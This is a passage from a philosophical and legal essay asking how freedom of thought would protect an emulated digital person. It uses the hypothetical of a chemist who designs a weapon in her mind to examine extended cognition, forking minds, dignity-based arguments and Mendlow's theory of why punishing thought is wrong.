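Carter and Palermos set a stricter condition than Otto's for counting a device as part of a person's mind. The person and the device must continuously affect each other through feedback loops. A list of phone numbers fails because its owner only stores and retrieves them. A laptop that its owner has spent two years adapting to their habits passes, but an identical new one does not. Carter and Palermos also discuss the artist Neil Harbisson, who was born seeing only in monochrome and now hears colours through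 a device fixed to his skull. Police tried to pull it off at a demonstration in 2012. If they had damaged it and scrambled his sense of colour, calling this damage to property would seem badly inadequate.

They also draw on *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a warrantless search of an arrested man's phone. The judges recognised how much of a person's life a phone records, but the decision still allows a search with a warrant. It therefore supports the kind of qualified protection Shaheed had in mind.

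One objection to Carter and Palermos is that a device is replaceable and its software easy to back up. They answer that, once bionic limbs work as well as natural ones, the same reasoning would treat an attack in which someone lost an arm as mere property damage. Their answer matters for the emulated chemist because her entire mind could be backed up. If replaceability reduced an attack to property damage, nothing anyone did to her could be an assault as long as a recent copy existed.

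Still, Carter and Palermos's argument is mainly about harm. An inspector who copies a file and leaves the original working has not disabled any faculty, so the argument does not by itself forbid inspection. They claim only that extended assault deserves serious consideration. Palermos's later book, *Cyborg Rights*, applies similar reasoning to mental privacy. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, warns that this reasoning could lead to an "undue assimilation". The warning is apt here because people have strong reasons to protect a phone whether or not they believe it is part of anyone's mind.

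### Four tests for a digital mind

These debates suggest four ways a court could draw the boundary of a digital person's mind. It could protect whatever is on the hardware that runs her. It could protect whatever serves as her memory or reasoning, as Otto's notebook serves as his memory. It could protect the processes that she alone can read, change or stop. Or it could protect whatever she experiences as her own memories and conclusions rather than as information from elsewhere.

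Suppose the chemist uses a scratch file for intermediate steps, rents a database of chemical properties from a company, and runs a simulation to predict how a compound will behave. She also starts a subprocess that pursues its own goals while it looks for flaws in her work. Finally, she forks, and the two instances exchange messages.

| Item | Physical location | Functional role | Exclusive control | Shared point of view |
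|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch file | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside if she recalls it as her own working |
| Rented database | Outside | Doubtful | Outside | Outside |
| Simulation | Depends on where it runs | Inside | Inside if she alone runs it | Only the results are inside |
| Subprocess with its own goals | Inside if it runs on her hardware | Inside if she relies on it without checking | Doubtful | Outside |
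| Messages between forks | Depends on where the forks run | Inside at first, less so as they diverge | Outside | Outside while they are separate |

The scratch file is easy to count as part of a digital person's mind because it resembles the working memory a human uses for mental arithmetic. A rule that didn't cover it would protect very little of how a digital person thinks.

The database is harder to place because it involves both stored facts and her queries. Anyone can rent the facts, and she did not put them there. On Carter and Palermos's test, simple lookups fall outside her mind because the influence runs only one way. But an official who read the company's logs of her queries could follow her reasoning from one compound to the next without touching her hardware. McCarthy-Jones's argument is much stronger for the queries than for the stored facts.

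The simulation matters most for public safety because it lets her find out whether the weapon would work. A human who could picture the reaction accurately would be imagining it, so the parity principle favours counting the simulation as part of her mind. She also adjusts the design after each result and runs it again, which is the kind of feedback loop that Carter and Palermos require. Yet a government would reasonably compare the program to a laboratory, where the law already regulates dangerous experiments. The point-of-view test gives a mixed answer because she experiences the results but not the calculation. Her not experiencing the calculation isn't enough to exclude it, since people aren't conscious of how they retrieve a memory either.

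A digital person might run a subprocess that disagrees with her or hides something from her. She would learn its conclusions much as she would learn a colleague's, which is a good reason to place it outside her mind even if it runs on her hardware. If the subprocess were a person, it would have its own inner sphere, and she could not claim its thoughts as hers. Her right to private thought would then do little to protect her from an inquiry into how she treated it, which is the concern behind Bostrom and Shulman's discussion of "mind crime".

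Location and control both give awkward results as tests of what belongs to a digital person's mind. Two strangers who rented space on the same chip would share an inner sphere if location decided the matter. If exclusive control decided it, a digital person whose hosting company could read her memory would have no inner sphere at all. To avoid that result, control would have to mean the control she is entitled to, which already assumes we know which parts are hers.

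### A mind that divides and reunites

The point-of-view test depends on knowing whose point of view it is, and forks make that uncertain. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagines being able to disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways to tackle the last problem. He divides his mind, works on one calculation with each half, then reunites it and writes up the better result. While his mind is divided, neither stream of consciousness is aware of the other's thinking. Afterwards, he remembers both calculations.

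Parfit thinks we would say that one person took the exam, because there was only one body and the mind soon reunited. He contrasts this with an operation that puts each half of a brain into a new body, producing two people who both remember the original life. They could live at opposite ends of the earth and later fail to recognise each other. He writes that it would be "intolerable" to deny that they were different people.

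The emulated chemist might fork for a minute to test two designs and then merge, or her forks might stay separate permanently. There may be no difference between these cases at the moment of copying.

Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters. The original person's relation to each successor contains everything important in ordinary survival, even though one person cannot be identical to two. He introduces "q-memory" for a memory of an experience that someone had, whether or not that was the person who now remembers it. Both of the chemist's forks would q-remember designing the weapon. David Lewis held instead, as Parfit later described his view, that two overlapping persons exist all along and share their stages before the division. On this view, the design already belonged to two people while the chemist was working it out, though she could not have known it.

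Parfit's approach is more useful for legal purposes because it lets a court ask directly what each fork has at stake in a memory. He also distinguishes continuity from connectedness. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of psychological links, while connectedness needs direct links, such as memories and intentions, and comes in degrees. Because continuity runs in one direction of time, each fork is continuous with the chemist who divided, but the forks are not continuous with each other. That supports giving each fork a separate inner sphere for everything it thinks after the split.

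### When messages between forks become expression

If two forks are separate people, a message between them looks like expression, which a state may restrict to protect national security. If they are still one divided mind, the message looks like thought. The state could not lawfully stop the chemist from recalling her design, but it might lawfully stop one fork from sending it to the other.

Clark and Chalmers leave some room for the idea that messages can be thought. They suggest that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple might serve the other as Otto's notebook serves Otto, and they foresee treating some social activity as "more akin to thought" than to communication. O'Callaghan and colleagues draw on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that a child's thinking begins as conversation with an adult and only later becomes inner speech. On that view, adults who think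 aloud together are doing something similar. McCarthy-Jones and Walmsley call this shared thinking "thoughtspeech" and would protect it absolutely when its purpose is to seek the truth.

This argument would protect too much if applied to the chemist's case. Two human engineers who discuss whether a bomb would work are seeking the truth in the ordinary sense. If their discussion were absolutely protected, the state could no longer restrict the exchange of weapon plans, even between people who had never been one person.

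Trust between the forks does not make their messages thought either. A new fork will probably accept the other's results without checking because they reason in the same way, but devoted couples also trust each other, and their letters are still expression. The exam case suggests a narrower rule, under which messages would count as thought only during a brief division that the person intends to end by reuniting, and only while each fork takes in the other's results as its own. Once one fork could seriously doubt the other, keep a secret from it or refuse to merge, they would be communicating as two people. The rule is imperfect because an intention to reunite is itself a private thought. The chemist might have to register a planned merger in advance, and even then the forks could change their minds.

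### Opening a shared memory to inspectors

Suppose one fork is frightened by the weapon and wants to show inspectors everything, while the other refuses. No one may compel a person to reveal their thoughts, but people may choose to reveal their own. A man who planned a robbery with a friend may tell the police what he remembers, and his friend's freedom of thought does not prevent it. For the same reason, the willing fork should be free to describe the design.

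Inspection would reveal more than testimony would. Immediately after the fork, the two minds are nearly identical, so reading one amounts to reading the other. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could use exact copies to find a mind's psychological vulnerabilities and perfect attacks that work on every copy. They also note that copies may earn their living from the intellectual property they embody, which digital piracy could threaten. Inspection carries a similar risk, because one copy's decision can expose all of them.

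Whether the willing fork may open the memory to inspection depends partly on where it is stored. If both forks write to a single shared store, opening it would expose whatever the unwilling fork had added since the split, and the willing fork has no right to waive protection for thoughts that were never its own. If each fork has its own copy, the willing fork has a stronger claim to open its copy, especially after the two have grown apart and the copy reveals less about what the other now thinks. The hardest case is a full inspection minutes after the split, because the memories belong equally to both forks but would reveal almost all of the unwilling fork's present mind. Consent that the chemist gave before forking would complicate this further.

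A veto for every fork would be easy to abuse, since the chemist could make a thousand copies and rely on one of them to refuse. Letting any single fork consent for all would be worse, because officials could copy her, pressure the copy until it agreed, and then use its consent against the original.

### Counting the holders of the right

Human rights treaties refer to "everyone", "no one" and "all individuals", which presupposes that people can be counted. A group of instances that split and merged every few seconds might have no definite number of members. Parfit accepts that a question about personal identity may have no answer, just as there may be no answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. If nobody can say how many people there are, it is hard to see who holds the right or who could waive it.

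Freedom of thought is less vulnerable than many other rights to the objection that digital persons are hard to count. Officials must count people to hold a vote or divide money equally, but they can obey a ban on reading or altering minds without knowing whether a machine holds one person or twelve. Counting becomes necessary when someone consents to inspection or brings a complaint. A state could then settle doubtful cases by convention, for instance by requiring instances to register as separate persons after a certain time apart, although any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

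Bostrom and Shulman offer another reply, that related instances might share collective rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or reputation. The law holds a person responsible for what they did years ago, and related instances may be more alike than a human being is to their distant past self. A group that claimed its messages fell within one inner sphere could fairly be asked to accept joint responsibility for what its members did. That would discourage opportunistic claims, but it could also punish a fork for a plan it had never heard of, which makes joint responsibility much less tolerable for crimes than for debts and reputations.

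### Moving work across the boundary

Both the chemist and the state would have reasons to rearrange her mind to suit whatever test a court adopted. Under a location test, she could buy a data centre, move every simulation onto it and claim that everything in the building was part of her mind. The state could limit how much memory she runs on, forcing her to store ordinary recollections elsewhere, where officials could read them.

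A test based on functional role could be manipulated in a similar way. The chemist could connect a database so closely that its answers arrived without effort and she accepted them automatically. She might even connect a robotic laboratory and describe its experiments as reasoning. Conversely, officials could require a delay or confirmation before each retrieval, until her own memories no longer counted as readily available.

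A test based on exclusive control would reward encryption. A digital person could encrypt a commercial weapons archive and claim it as part of herself. A law obliging every digital person to deposit a spare key with the government would end exclusive control and leave none of them with an inner sphere. The point-of-view test would be harder to exploit, but she could still program her tools to deliver their results as memories, or absorb a subprocess just before inspectors arrived. The state could exploit this test too, by partitioning her mind so that some of her memories no longer reached her as her own.

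Courts could limit this by looking at how a component had worked over a long period and disregarding changes that either side made to shift the boundary. They could also exclude anything that acts on the physical world, such as the robotic laboratory. Neither rule would exclude a simulation that the chemist had used every day for years, that affected nothing outside her hardware, and that had shown her how to make the weapon work.

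## Why the protection is absolute, and whether dignity can support it

If a simulation like that is part of the chemist's mind, the ICCPR never allows the state to restrict it. Whether the protection should be absolute depends on the reasons for it, which the treaty does not give. Defenders of the rule argue that thought alone harms no one, that governments cannot control it anyway, that democracy and other rights depend on it, and that controlling it insults a person's standing as a rational being.

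Ligthart and colleagues point out that justifying the right is not enough to justify making it absolute. Most rights rest on good reasons and still have exceptions. Anyone arguing for absoluteness has to show either that respecting the right never deprives other people of anything important, or that no loss to them could justify infringing it.

### Whether thought is harmless

Bublitz argues that inner thoughts cause no direct setbacks to others. If that were always true, an absolute right would never require courts to choose between a thinker and a victim.

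How far the emulated chemist undermines this argument depends on what "harm" means. A harm leaves someone worse off, while a risk is only a chance of harm. In criminal law, preparation generally means taking steps towards an offence one intends to commit.

The chemist's finished design has harmed no one. Her weapon is a physical device, so someone would still have to obtain materials, make it and deliver it, and the state can intervene at each stage. The design is not preparation either, because she has not decided to use it. Even if she had, her intention would be unexecuted, and Shaheed includes unexecuted intentions among the thoughts that, on a widely held view, states must never punish.

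The design does create a risk that could be large. Suppose the weapon would kill a million people if used, and finishing the design raises the chance of its use from one in ten million to one in ten thousand. The expected number of deaths rises from 0.1 to 100, although nobody has been hurt and probably nobody will be. The chemist can't fully control this risk, because a thief could break into her hardware and copy the design from her memory.

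Unlike a device, a program can be completed in thought. If someone works out every line of a program that would disable hospital computers, she has nothing left to build. The program harms nobody until she releases it, but the state may have only one chance to stop her.

A mathematical proof is also complete once she has worked it out. Suppose her proof gives a fast way to break a common form of encryption. Knowing the method harms nobody, but if she already holds other people's encrypted messages, she could read them entirely in thought, and those people would lose their privacy without any further outward act. The "mind crime" that worries Bostrom and Shulman would be a much worse harm of this kind.

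So private thought can occasionally do harm, and an unused design can create a serious risk without causing harm. A defender of the absolute right might reply that human experts also have dangerous knowledge. A virologist may know how to make a disease spread more easily, and governments respond by controlling laboratories and materials, not by interfering with the virologist's memory. This is a good reason to doubt that risk alone justifies intruding on a mind. But the virologist's knowledge is still dangerous, so the case for leaving the virologist alone must rest on something other than harmlessness.

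### Whether thought is out of reach

In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), John Locke argued that a government has only outward force, which cannot change what people believe. Immanuel Kant similarly held that others can force a person to act but not to adopt a goal. On this view, absolute freedom of thought is close to a description of how minds work.

Human minds are already less secure than this suggests. In 2019, McCarthy-Jones described experiments in which researchers decoded basic intentions from brain activity. When people played a shooting game in a scanner, researchers could predict some of their intended movements but not their intention to fire, because the emotions of firing or coming under fire obscured the signal. That intention stayed private because of a technical obstacle that better equipment might remove.

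The emulated chemist lacks even that protection, since officials can inspect and edit her directly. They might misunderstand what they found, which is a reason for caution, but one that would weaken as their methods improved.

The inaccessibility of thought was never a good basis for a right. People need rights against things that others can do to them, so a ban on reading or controlling thought would be pointless if nobody could do either. States may have accepted an absolute rule partly because minds were hard to control and they gave up little by accepting it. But that difficulty gives them no reason to keep the rule once they can break it.

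### Democracy and other rights

Cassin's description of freedom of thought as the origin of all other rights suggests a stronger argument. Citizens of a democracy choose the laws that bind them, and McCarthy-Jones argues that they can do this only if they control their own minds. If the government has installed a citizen's opinions, that citizen can still vote, but the vote is no longer an independent judgement of the government's conduct.

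This argument fits the dissidents whom the Universal Declaration's drafters had in mind. Ligthart and colleagues find it harder to reconcile with a right that also covers trivial or politically irrelevant thoughts. In *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011), the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin raises a similar problem about art. She thinks Stravinsky's right to compose should not depend on whether *The Rite of Spring* makes its listeners democrats or fascists.

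The chemist's weapon design contributes nothing to self-government, so the democratic argument protects her only indirectly. Inspectors searching for the design would probably come across her political opinions, and a government that could read digital minds could identify its opponents before they spoke.

That is a strong reason to deny governments the power, but it requires comparing one danger with another. If the weapon threatened to destroy the democracy itself, the argument might support a search. The argument would also give little protection to digital persons in a country that did not let them vote.

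### The dignity argument

The argument from dignity does not depend on thought being harmless or useful. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished dignity from price. An equivalent can replace anything that has a price, but nothing can replace a person. Persons have dignity because they can reason and govern themselves by principles. Kant concluded that we must always treat persons as ends in themselves and never merely as means.

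Applied to freedom of thought, the argument can be set out as follows:

1. A digital person can reason, judge what is true and set goals for herself.
2. Any being with these capacities has a standing that gives her authority over her own mind.
3. Reading, punishing or altering her thoughts by force denies her that authority.
4. No benefit to other people, however great, can justify denying it.
5. Therefore, nobody may ever read, punish or alter her thoughts by force.

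The first premise does not depend on biology or on how much a mind can achieve on its own. A digital person who thinks a thousand times faster than a human satisfies it just as well, so this argument extends to digital persons more easily than the others. Protecting an AI that could suffer but not reason would require a different argument.

*Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference* (Burri, 2016) quotes the philosopher Warren Quinn defending something close to the second premise. Quinn argued that people should have the primary say over their bodies and minds because a person consists of a body and mind. In his view, a morality that let others overrule a person whenever it was best for the group would treat that person as "a cell in the collective whole".

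The dignity argument also explains why an inspection the chemist never noticed would still wrong her, since officials would have made a decision that was hers to make.

Other moral grounds protect the chemist less completely. Ligthart and colleagues consider well-being, which explains what is wrong with games that use random rewards to keep people playing longer than they want. But if the design frightened her, deleting it might improve her well-being. They also consider autonomy of thought, meaning control over the contents of one's own mind. That counts against deletion, but less clearly against inspection, which could leave her in full control of what she thinks.

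### What a thinker needs

Shiffrin gives a fuller account of why authority over one's own mind matters. She bases freedom of speech on people's interests as thinkers, rather than on speakers, listeners or democracy. One of these is an interest in using the imagination, which includes exploring situations that do not or could not exist. The chemist does this when she simulates an unbuilt weapon.

People also have an interest in forming beliefs and intentions through processes that outside forces do not largely control. Editing the chemist would violate that interest. People also have an interest in choosing when and to whom they reveal their thoughts, which inspection would violate.

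Shiffrin does not rank thoughts by topic. In her view, thoughts about politics are no more central to a person than thoughts about friends or death. Her account therefore supports the broad reading of "thought" in a way the democratic argument cannot.

She also describes communication as creating a "workshop-like space" in which people can try out an idea, revise it or reject it before acting on it. People can make a claim tentatively, which they can't do with a physical act such as a punch. Because their memories are limited, human beings often need to write down a complex idea before they can assess it. The chemist can do all this in her head. She may have to work through the design to understand how terrible the weapon would be and decide that nobody should build it. Officials who intervened at the first alarming idea would prevent her from reaching that conclusion.

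The workshop comparison works less well when trying something out also produces the finished thing, as writing a complete draft of the hospital program would. Shiffrin accepts that the line between speech and action is not especially clear, and a digital mind would blur it further. She also argues for strong protection of speech, which is a weaker conclusion than absolute protection of thought. The fourth premise of the dignity argument therefore needs separate support.

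### Inviolability as a status

Some of that support comes from a debate about whether someone may violate one person's rights to prevent more violations. Burri describes a killer who ties five people to a trolley track and sends a runaway trolley towards them. A bystander could save the five by pushing a massive man off a bridge into its path, which would kill him. Most people think this would be wrong. But if rights exist because killings are bad, it seems odd that the man's right forbids one killing that would prevent five. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology.

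Frances Kamm, who developed a suggestion by Robert Nozick, answers that rights express people's inviolability, a moral status that depends on what others may permissibly do to them. Minimising bad events is not their primary purpose. The killer disregards the status of the five people on the track but does not lower it, because he still ought not to kill them. But if pushing the massive man were permissible, everyone would be less inviolable, including the five.

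Thomas Nagel's *Personal Rights and Public Space* (1995) likewise treats inviolability as a status that does not depend on costs and benefits. Nagel argues that the state has no legitimate authority over the content of a person's mind, and he defends even bigoted speech on that basis. In a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he says he would rather face a significantly higher risk of murder than lose his right not to be murdered, because the status of having that right is "vitally important" in itself.

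Someone might similarly accept a higher risk of dying from the chemist's weapon so that no official may inspect their mind. But Nagel was choosing for himself, while an absolute right would also impose the risk on people who would have chosen differently.

Even Kamm does not regard inviolability as unlimited. Burri explains that people are rational but also have feelings and care whether they live or die. What happens to them therefore matters morally, as well as what others may do to them, and either may prevail in a particular case. Kamm's account can explain why saving five people does not justify killing one, but it does not establish that saving a million could never justify reading one person's mind.

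The chemist also differs from the massive man, who has nothing to do with the danger. Michael Otsuka argues that sovereignty over oneself includes the right to enforce it, sometimes at the expense of innocent bystanders. Burri agrees that people may defend themselves against attackers but denies that they may enforce their sovereignty at the expense of bystanders. Until the chemist decides to use the weapon, she resembles a bystander who happens to know something dangerous. She becomes an attacker if she decides to use it and starts to act.

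This is a problem for anyone who bases absolute freedom of thought on inviolability. Article 6 of the ICCPR prohibits only arbitrary killing, so police may sometimes lawfully kill an attacker. If they could destroy the chemist's hardware to stop an attack, it is hard to see why they could not delete the design instead. A Kantian might answer that killing her stops what she has chosen to do, while editing her replaces her choice with someone else's. Many people in her position would still rather lose the design than be killed.

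### Kagan's reply about being worth saving

Shelly Kagan objects that inviolability is only one sign of a person's moral importance. Another is saveability, or how much others may do to save that person. A rule against pushing the massive man makes everyone less violable but also less saveable. An absolute ban on mind inspection would likewise protect all of us more from inspectors but less from weapons like the chemist's, and it is not obvious that this would raise our status overall.

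Kamm suggests in reply that having a rational will may give people a higher status than being creatures who feel and care about staying alive. This nearly assumes what she needs to prove. Nagel (2008), in *The Value of Inviolability*, is more cautious about a related conflict. He is willing to call a guaranteed social minimum a right, as long as the label does not settle whether positive rights (claims to be provided with something) take priority over rights against interference. A right to be rescued from a weapon would raise the same question.

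A better reply to Kagan is to ask, as Quinn did, what treatment is fitting for a being who can reason, rather than to compare amounts of importance. Even if a stranger urgently needs rescuing, the chemist's mind does not belong to the stranger. This explains why her wishes about her own mind should normally come first, but not why they should prevail in every case, since the people the weapon would kill can also reason and their deaths would destroy their minds.

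### Moral theories that allow exceptions

Ligthart and colleagues raise a more general problem for absolute rights. Philosophers usually defend a right by weighing its harms and benefits, by asking whether people would choose it in a hypothetical social contract, or by testing it against common moral intuitions. These methods all tend to support rights with exceptions, at least for extreme cases such as avoiding a catastrophe.

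In the chemist's case, someone weighing the harms would compare one intrusion with a possible mass killing. People agreeing on a social contract, without knowing whether they would be the chemist or a potential victim, would have reason to allow at least a narrow exception. Many people's intuitions would probably favour an exception too.

Kant's theory is the main alternative, since some interpreters think it justifies absolute rights not to be killed or lied to. But Ligthart and colleagues note that most people think it is right to lie to prevent a killing, which makes the theory controversial. They warn legal scholars not to assume that absolute freedom of thought has a clear moral justification.

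One reply is that an absolute law can be sensible even if morality allows exceptions, because officials may exaggerate threats, conceal mistakes and use an exception far more often than they should. This risk is especially great for digital persons, because a government could inspect thousands of instances at once. The risk of abuse is probably the best practical argument for an absolute rule. But the argument depends on consequences, so it weakens as private thought becomes more dangerous.

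Nagel's work suggests a reply based on dignity. An exception would change everyone's status, including that of people whose minds the state never inspected. Each person would have authority over their own mind only until enough other people needed access to it. Someone who takes this loss as seriously as Nagel does may accept that no benefit could justify it, but the usual methods of moral argument offer little to persuade anyone else.

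### Protecting the thinker but not every thought

Even if dignity is absolute, it may not protect everything a person thinks of. Kant attributed dignity to persons, and a weapon design is not a person. Police can seize a novelist's manuscript as evidence without denying that the novelist is a rational being. A government could argue the same about deleting a program from the chemist's memory.

A thought can be more closely connected to the rest of a mind than the comparison suggests. The chemist's design relies on the same chemistry as her other work. If officials deleted only the finished design, she might work it out again in an afternoon. To prevent that, they would have to remove some of her knowledge, her skills or the curiosity that led her to the design, and they would then be deciding what kind of thinker she could be.

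This is a good reply while she is working on the design or could easily recreate it. It is less convincing if she has sealed a finished program in a separate file, has not opened it for a year and could not rewrite it. Destroying that file would not change her values or her ability to reason. A proof would usually be harder to separate from the rest of her thinking, because understanding it may change what else she believes.

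Dignity also counts more clearly against editing thoughts than against inspecting them. Ligthart and colleagues developed their account of respect for cases in which someone alters another person's thoughts, and they say only that some of it may apply elsewhere. They consider such alteration disrespectful if it damages the person's rational capacities, or fails to engage those capacities when it could and should. Inspection takes away the chemist's choice about what to disclose, and knowing that someone is watching may make her more cautious, but she can still reason and reach her own conclusions.

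### What dignity would forbid and what it would leave open

If no benefit to others can justify denying someone's standing as a rational being, the clearest case for an absolute ban is forcibly changing the chemist's beliefs or values, because the state would be replacing her judgement with its own. The ban would also cover damaging her ability to reason and punishing her merely for having thought of the weapon. The legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow would treat such punishment as a question of mental integrity. Open-ended inspections of her mind would be banned as well, because officials who search a whole mind for unacceptable ideas claim the authority over its content that Nagel says they lack.

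A brief inspection of a digital person's mind for one particular design and the deletion of a program she keeps apart from the rest of her thinking are harder to classify. Dignity is a strong reason against both, but an absolute ban on them would require showing that any forced entry into a mind, however limited, denies the person's standing as a rational being. Neither Kant's distinction between dignity and price nor Kamm's account of inviolability establishes that.

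A protection based on dignity would leave the state free to act outside her mind. The state could try to persuade her to abandon the design, since persuasion engages her reason. It could also require her hosting company to guard against theft, and it would keep its existing powers over laboratories, materials and messages.

Limits on computing power are a borderline case. Shiffrin would judge a law by its effects and rationale as well as by what it openly bans. In an electricity shortage, a government could ration computing power for everyone, as long as digital persons still had enough to think properly. But cutting the chemist's share to stop her from finishing a particular line of thought would attack her thinking.

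The state might also disconnect her from outside networks if she became dangerous. Shiffrin argues that rightfully detained prisoners keep their moral right to free speech despite losing much of their control over their lives, so confinement need not deny that someone is a thinker. But Shiffrin also describes prisoners in solitary confinement who suffer hallucinations and paranoia, because people need others to help them test what is real. An emulated human being might deteriorate in the same way. Her jailers would then have to let her talk to someone, and conversations long enough to keep her sane might also let her pass on a program or a proof.

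## Punishing thoughts and securing the conditions for thinking

If the state disconnects the chemist because of a program she worked out in her head, officials will probably call it a precaution, though she may call it a punishment. The difference matters because many lawyers think a state may never punish thought, while almost everyone accepts that it may guard against danger. Shaheed's 2021 report to the UN General Assembly is the fullest official attempt to set out what freedom of thought forbids states to do and what it might require them to provide.

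### The four proposed elements

Shaheed proposes that nobody may force a person to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts or impermissibly alter their thoughts, and that states should foster an environment in which people can think freely. For a digital person, these four elements would mean roughly the following.

| Element | Meaning for a digital person |
|---|---|
| No forced disclosure | Officials may not make her report her thoughts, and arguably may not inspect her |
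| No punishment | She may not lose liberty, property or running time because of what she has thought |
| No impermissible alteration | Officials may not edit her without her free and informed consent |
| An enabling environment | She has enough computing power, memory and information to think |

The proposals have limited legal weight. A special rapporteur is an independent expert whose reports don't bind states or courts, and Shaheed describes the elements only as "possible" attributes of the right. O'Callaghan and colleagues note that his report was the UN's first substantive treatment of freedom of thought since 1948, and that no legal authority has settled what the right protects. Bublitz told Shaheed that freedom of thought was "the only human right without any real application".

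Shaheed asked the UN human rights system to adopt a general comment on freedom of thought, which would carry more weight, but none has followed. The Human Rights Committee's next general comment, No. 38, is on freedom of association (Marquez 2026, *UN Issues Progressive New Guidance on Freedom of Association*). The UN Human Rights Council, a body of government representatives, has since named freedom of thought among the rights that neurotechnology challenges. In December 2025, Ligthart and Istace were still asking for clarification of what the right means and what limits it permits in their *Guiding Principles for States on Human Rights*.

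Shaheed counts four elements, but the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre divides the inner sphere into three protections, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *The future of freedom of thought* (2026). Of Shaheed's four, the enabling environment is the most disputed, and the ban on punishment is probably the least disputed.

### Thoughts a state may not punish

Shaheed reports a widely held view that states must never punish or sanction people for mere thoughts, including beliefs, desires, fantasies and unexecuted intentions. On this view, the state could not punish the chemist for believing that humanity ought to end, wanting to see her weapon work, imagining a city after its use, or deciding to build it next month but never acting on the decision. Her design is more know-how than belief or desire, but the list of protected thoughts is open-ended, and it would be strange to protect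 her decision to kill people while punishing her for knowing how.

The ban also covers thoughts that officials wrongly attribute to someone. The apostasy laws Shaheed discusses show why. In 2020 as many as 21 countries made it a crime to abandon a religion, and 12 of them allowed the death penalty. Authorities may wrongly infer a loss of faith from someone's behavior. If the right covered only thoughts a person really had, a believer wrongly condemned for apostasy could not invoke it, and the state would benefit from its own error.

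Officials could easily make such errors about digital persons. An instance that imagines being a poisoner to design an antidote might look, on inspection, much like one planning a poisoning. If the state paused every fork of the chemist because one had formed an intention to kill, it would attribute that intention to forks that might never have had it. Better inspection would reduce these mistakes but would not make punishment permissible, because the ban applies equally to thoughts that officials read correctly.

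### Why the usual reasons are not enough

Lawyers usually defend the ban on punishing thought by saying that thoughts are harmless, innocent or impossible to prove. Mendlow rejects all three reasons in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018).

Mendlow argues that a considered intention to kill can be as dangerous as reckless driving, which the law readily punishes. People who have made a decision feel pressure to follow through and tend to discount evidence against it. He is more cautious about punishing thoughts that are complete without action, a category he takes from the legal philosopher Antony Duff and that includes fantasies. The chemist's hospital program fits this category badly because, although it is complete in thought, it may be more dangerous than most people's intentions.

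Not all thoughts are innocent. By forming an intention to kill, a person knowingly creates a risk, and the intended victim can reasonably resent this even if nothing happens.

As for proof, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that no earthly court can search the heart. Mendlow replies that courts already accept confessions and diaries as evidence of intent. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacking case, an accomplice's account of the plan seems to have been the only proof that the defendant was willing to kill if a driver resisted. Blackstone's objection would be weaker still for a digital person, since officials could inspect her intentions directly.

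Duff offers a different defence, based on autonomy. He argues that the law should treat people as able to change their minds until they begin to commit a crime. Mendlow objects that this assumes an intention isn't already a punishable wrong, which is the point in dispute.

He accepts that policing thought would be oppressive and prone to error, and that this is a good reason not to try. But that reason does not explain why each punishment wrongs the person who suffers it. Similarly, torture often produces unreliable information, but that is not the main reason its victims have to complain.

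### Punishing only what the state may prevent

Mendlow's own explanation combines two principles. The first, which he calls the Enforceability Constraint, is that the state may punish a type of wrongdoing only if it may, in principle, use reasonable force to stop that wrongdoing simply because it is wrong. For example, police may take illegal cigarettes from a seller's hand, so the constraint allows the state to punish the sale.

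The words "in principle" matter because the state may punish some acts that the police may not stop in practice. Mendlow imagines a man making methamphetamine in a treehouse, whom the police could stop only by cutting down the tree and paralysing him. They may not do that, since he has a right not to be paralysed, but the state may still punish him because he has no right to make the drug.

The second principle is a right to mental integrity, which protects people from direct and forcible manipulation of their minds. Suppose the police could release a gas that made people abandon criminal intentions. Using it on people merely because their intentions were wicked would violate this right. Since the state may not forcibly remove a thought merely because it is wicked, under the Enforceability Constraint it may not punish the thought for that reason either. Mendlow regards punishing thought as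 indirect mind control.

He finds a similar connection in American law. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on privately possessing obscene material, partly because the government may not control people's private thoughts. The Court treated the law as an attempt to control minds, even though taking away a film does not alter anyone's brain.

Mendlow does not claim to prove either principle fully. He supports the Enforceability Constraint by arguing that if stopping someone by force would violate a right, imposing terrible consequences for the same thing would violate it too. That is plausible for long prison sentences. He concedes in a footnote that the argument may not rule out lighter punishments, so it could permit a small fine for a murderous thought. Shaheed's wording would cover such a fine because it includes sanctions as well as punishment.

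### When prevention is easy

Mendlow also imagines a device that reliably detects malevolent intentions and removes them without other damage. Such a device is science fiction for human beings, but editing the chemist would do the same thing if it were done well.

The Enforceability Constraint limits what the state may do, whatever it is able to do, so easy prevention does not defeat the argument. Mendlow introduces the device to show that his objection to mind control does not depend on side effects. If the state edited the chemist's intention because it was wicked, he would object to a perfect edit as much as to a clumsy one.

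But easy prevention removes a practical safeguard. If a human being's right to mental integrity turned out to be weak, the crudeness of drugs and surgery would still offer some protection, whereas the chemist would have only the right. If a court decided that cleanly deleting an intention wronged nobody, Mendlow's reason for not imprisoning her for that intention would also disappear.

Scholars also disagree about which ban explains the other. Brennan-Marquez, in *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (2019), agrees that the powers to punish and to control are connected, but thinks the connection runs the other way, so that the state may control only what it may punish. The ban on editing thoughts would then depend partly on the ban on punishing them, and we would still need to explain why the state may not punish thought.

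Wallace-Wolf (2021), in *Think Again*, appeals to people's fundamental moral interest in thinking, without mentioning control. Part of thinking is believing and intending whatever seems warranted, even when one is badly wrong. The interest therefore covers intentions, which Wallace-Wolf considers harder to protect than beliefs because they aim at action and need not contribute to any exchange of ideas. This interest is probably a safer basis for protecting digital persons, because it would not weaken if editing became precise or socially acceptable. Making the protection absolute requires a further argument, since interests can usually give way to stronger ones.

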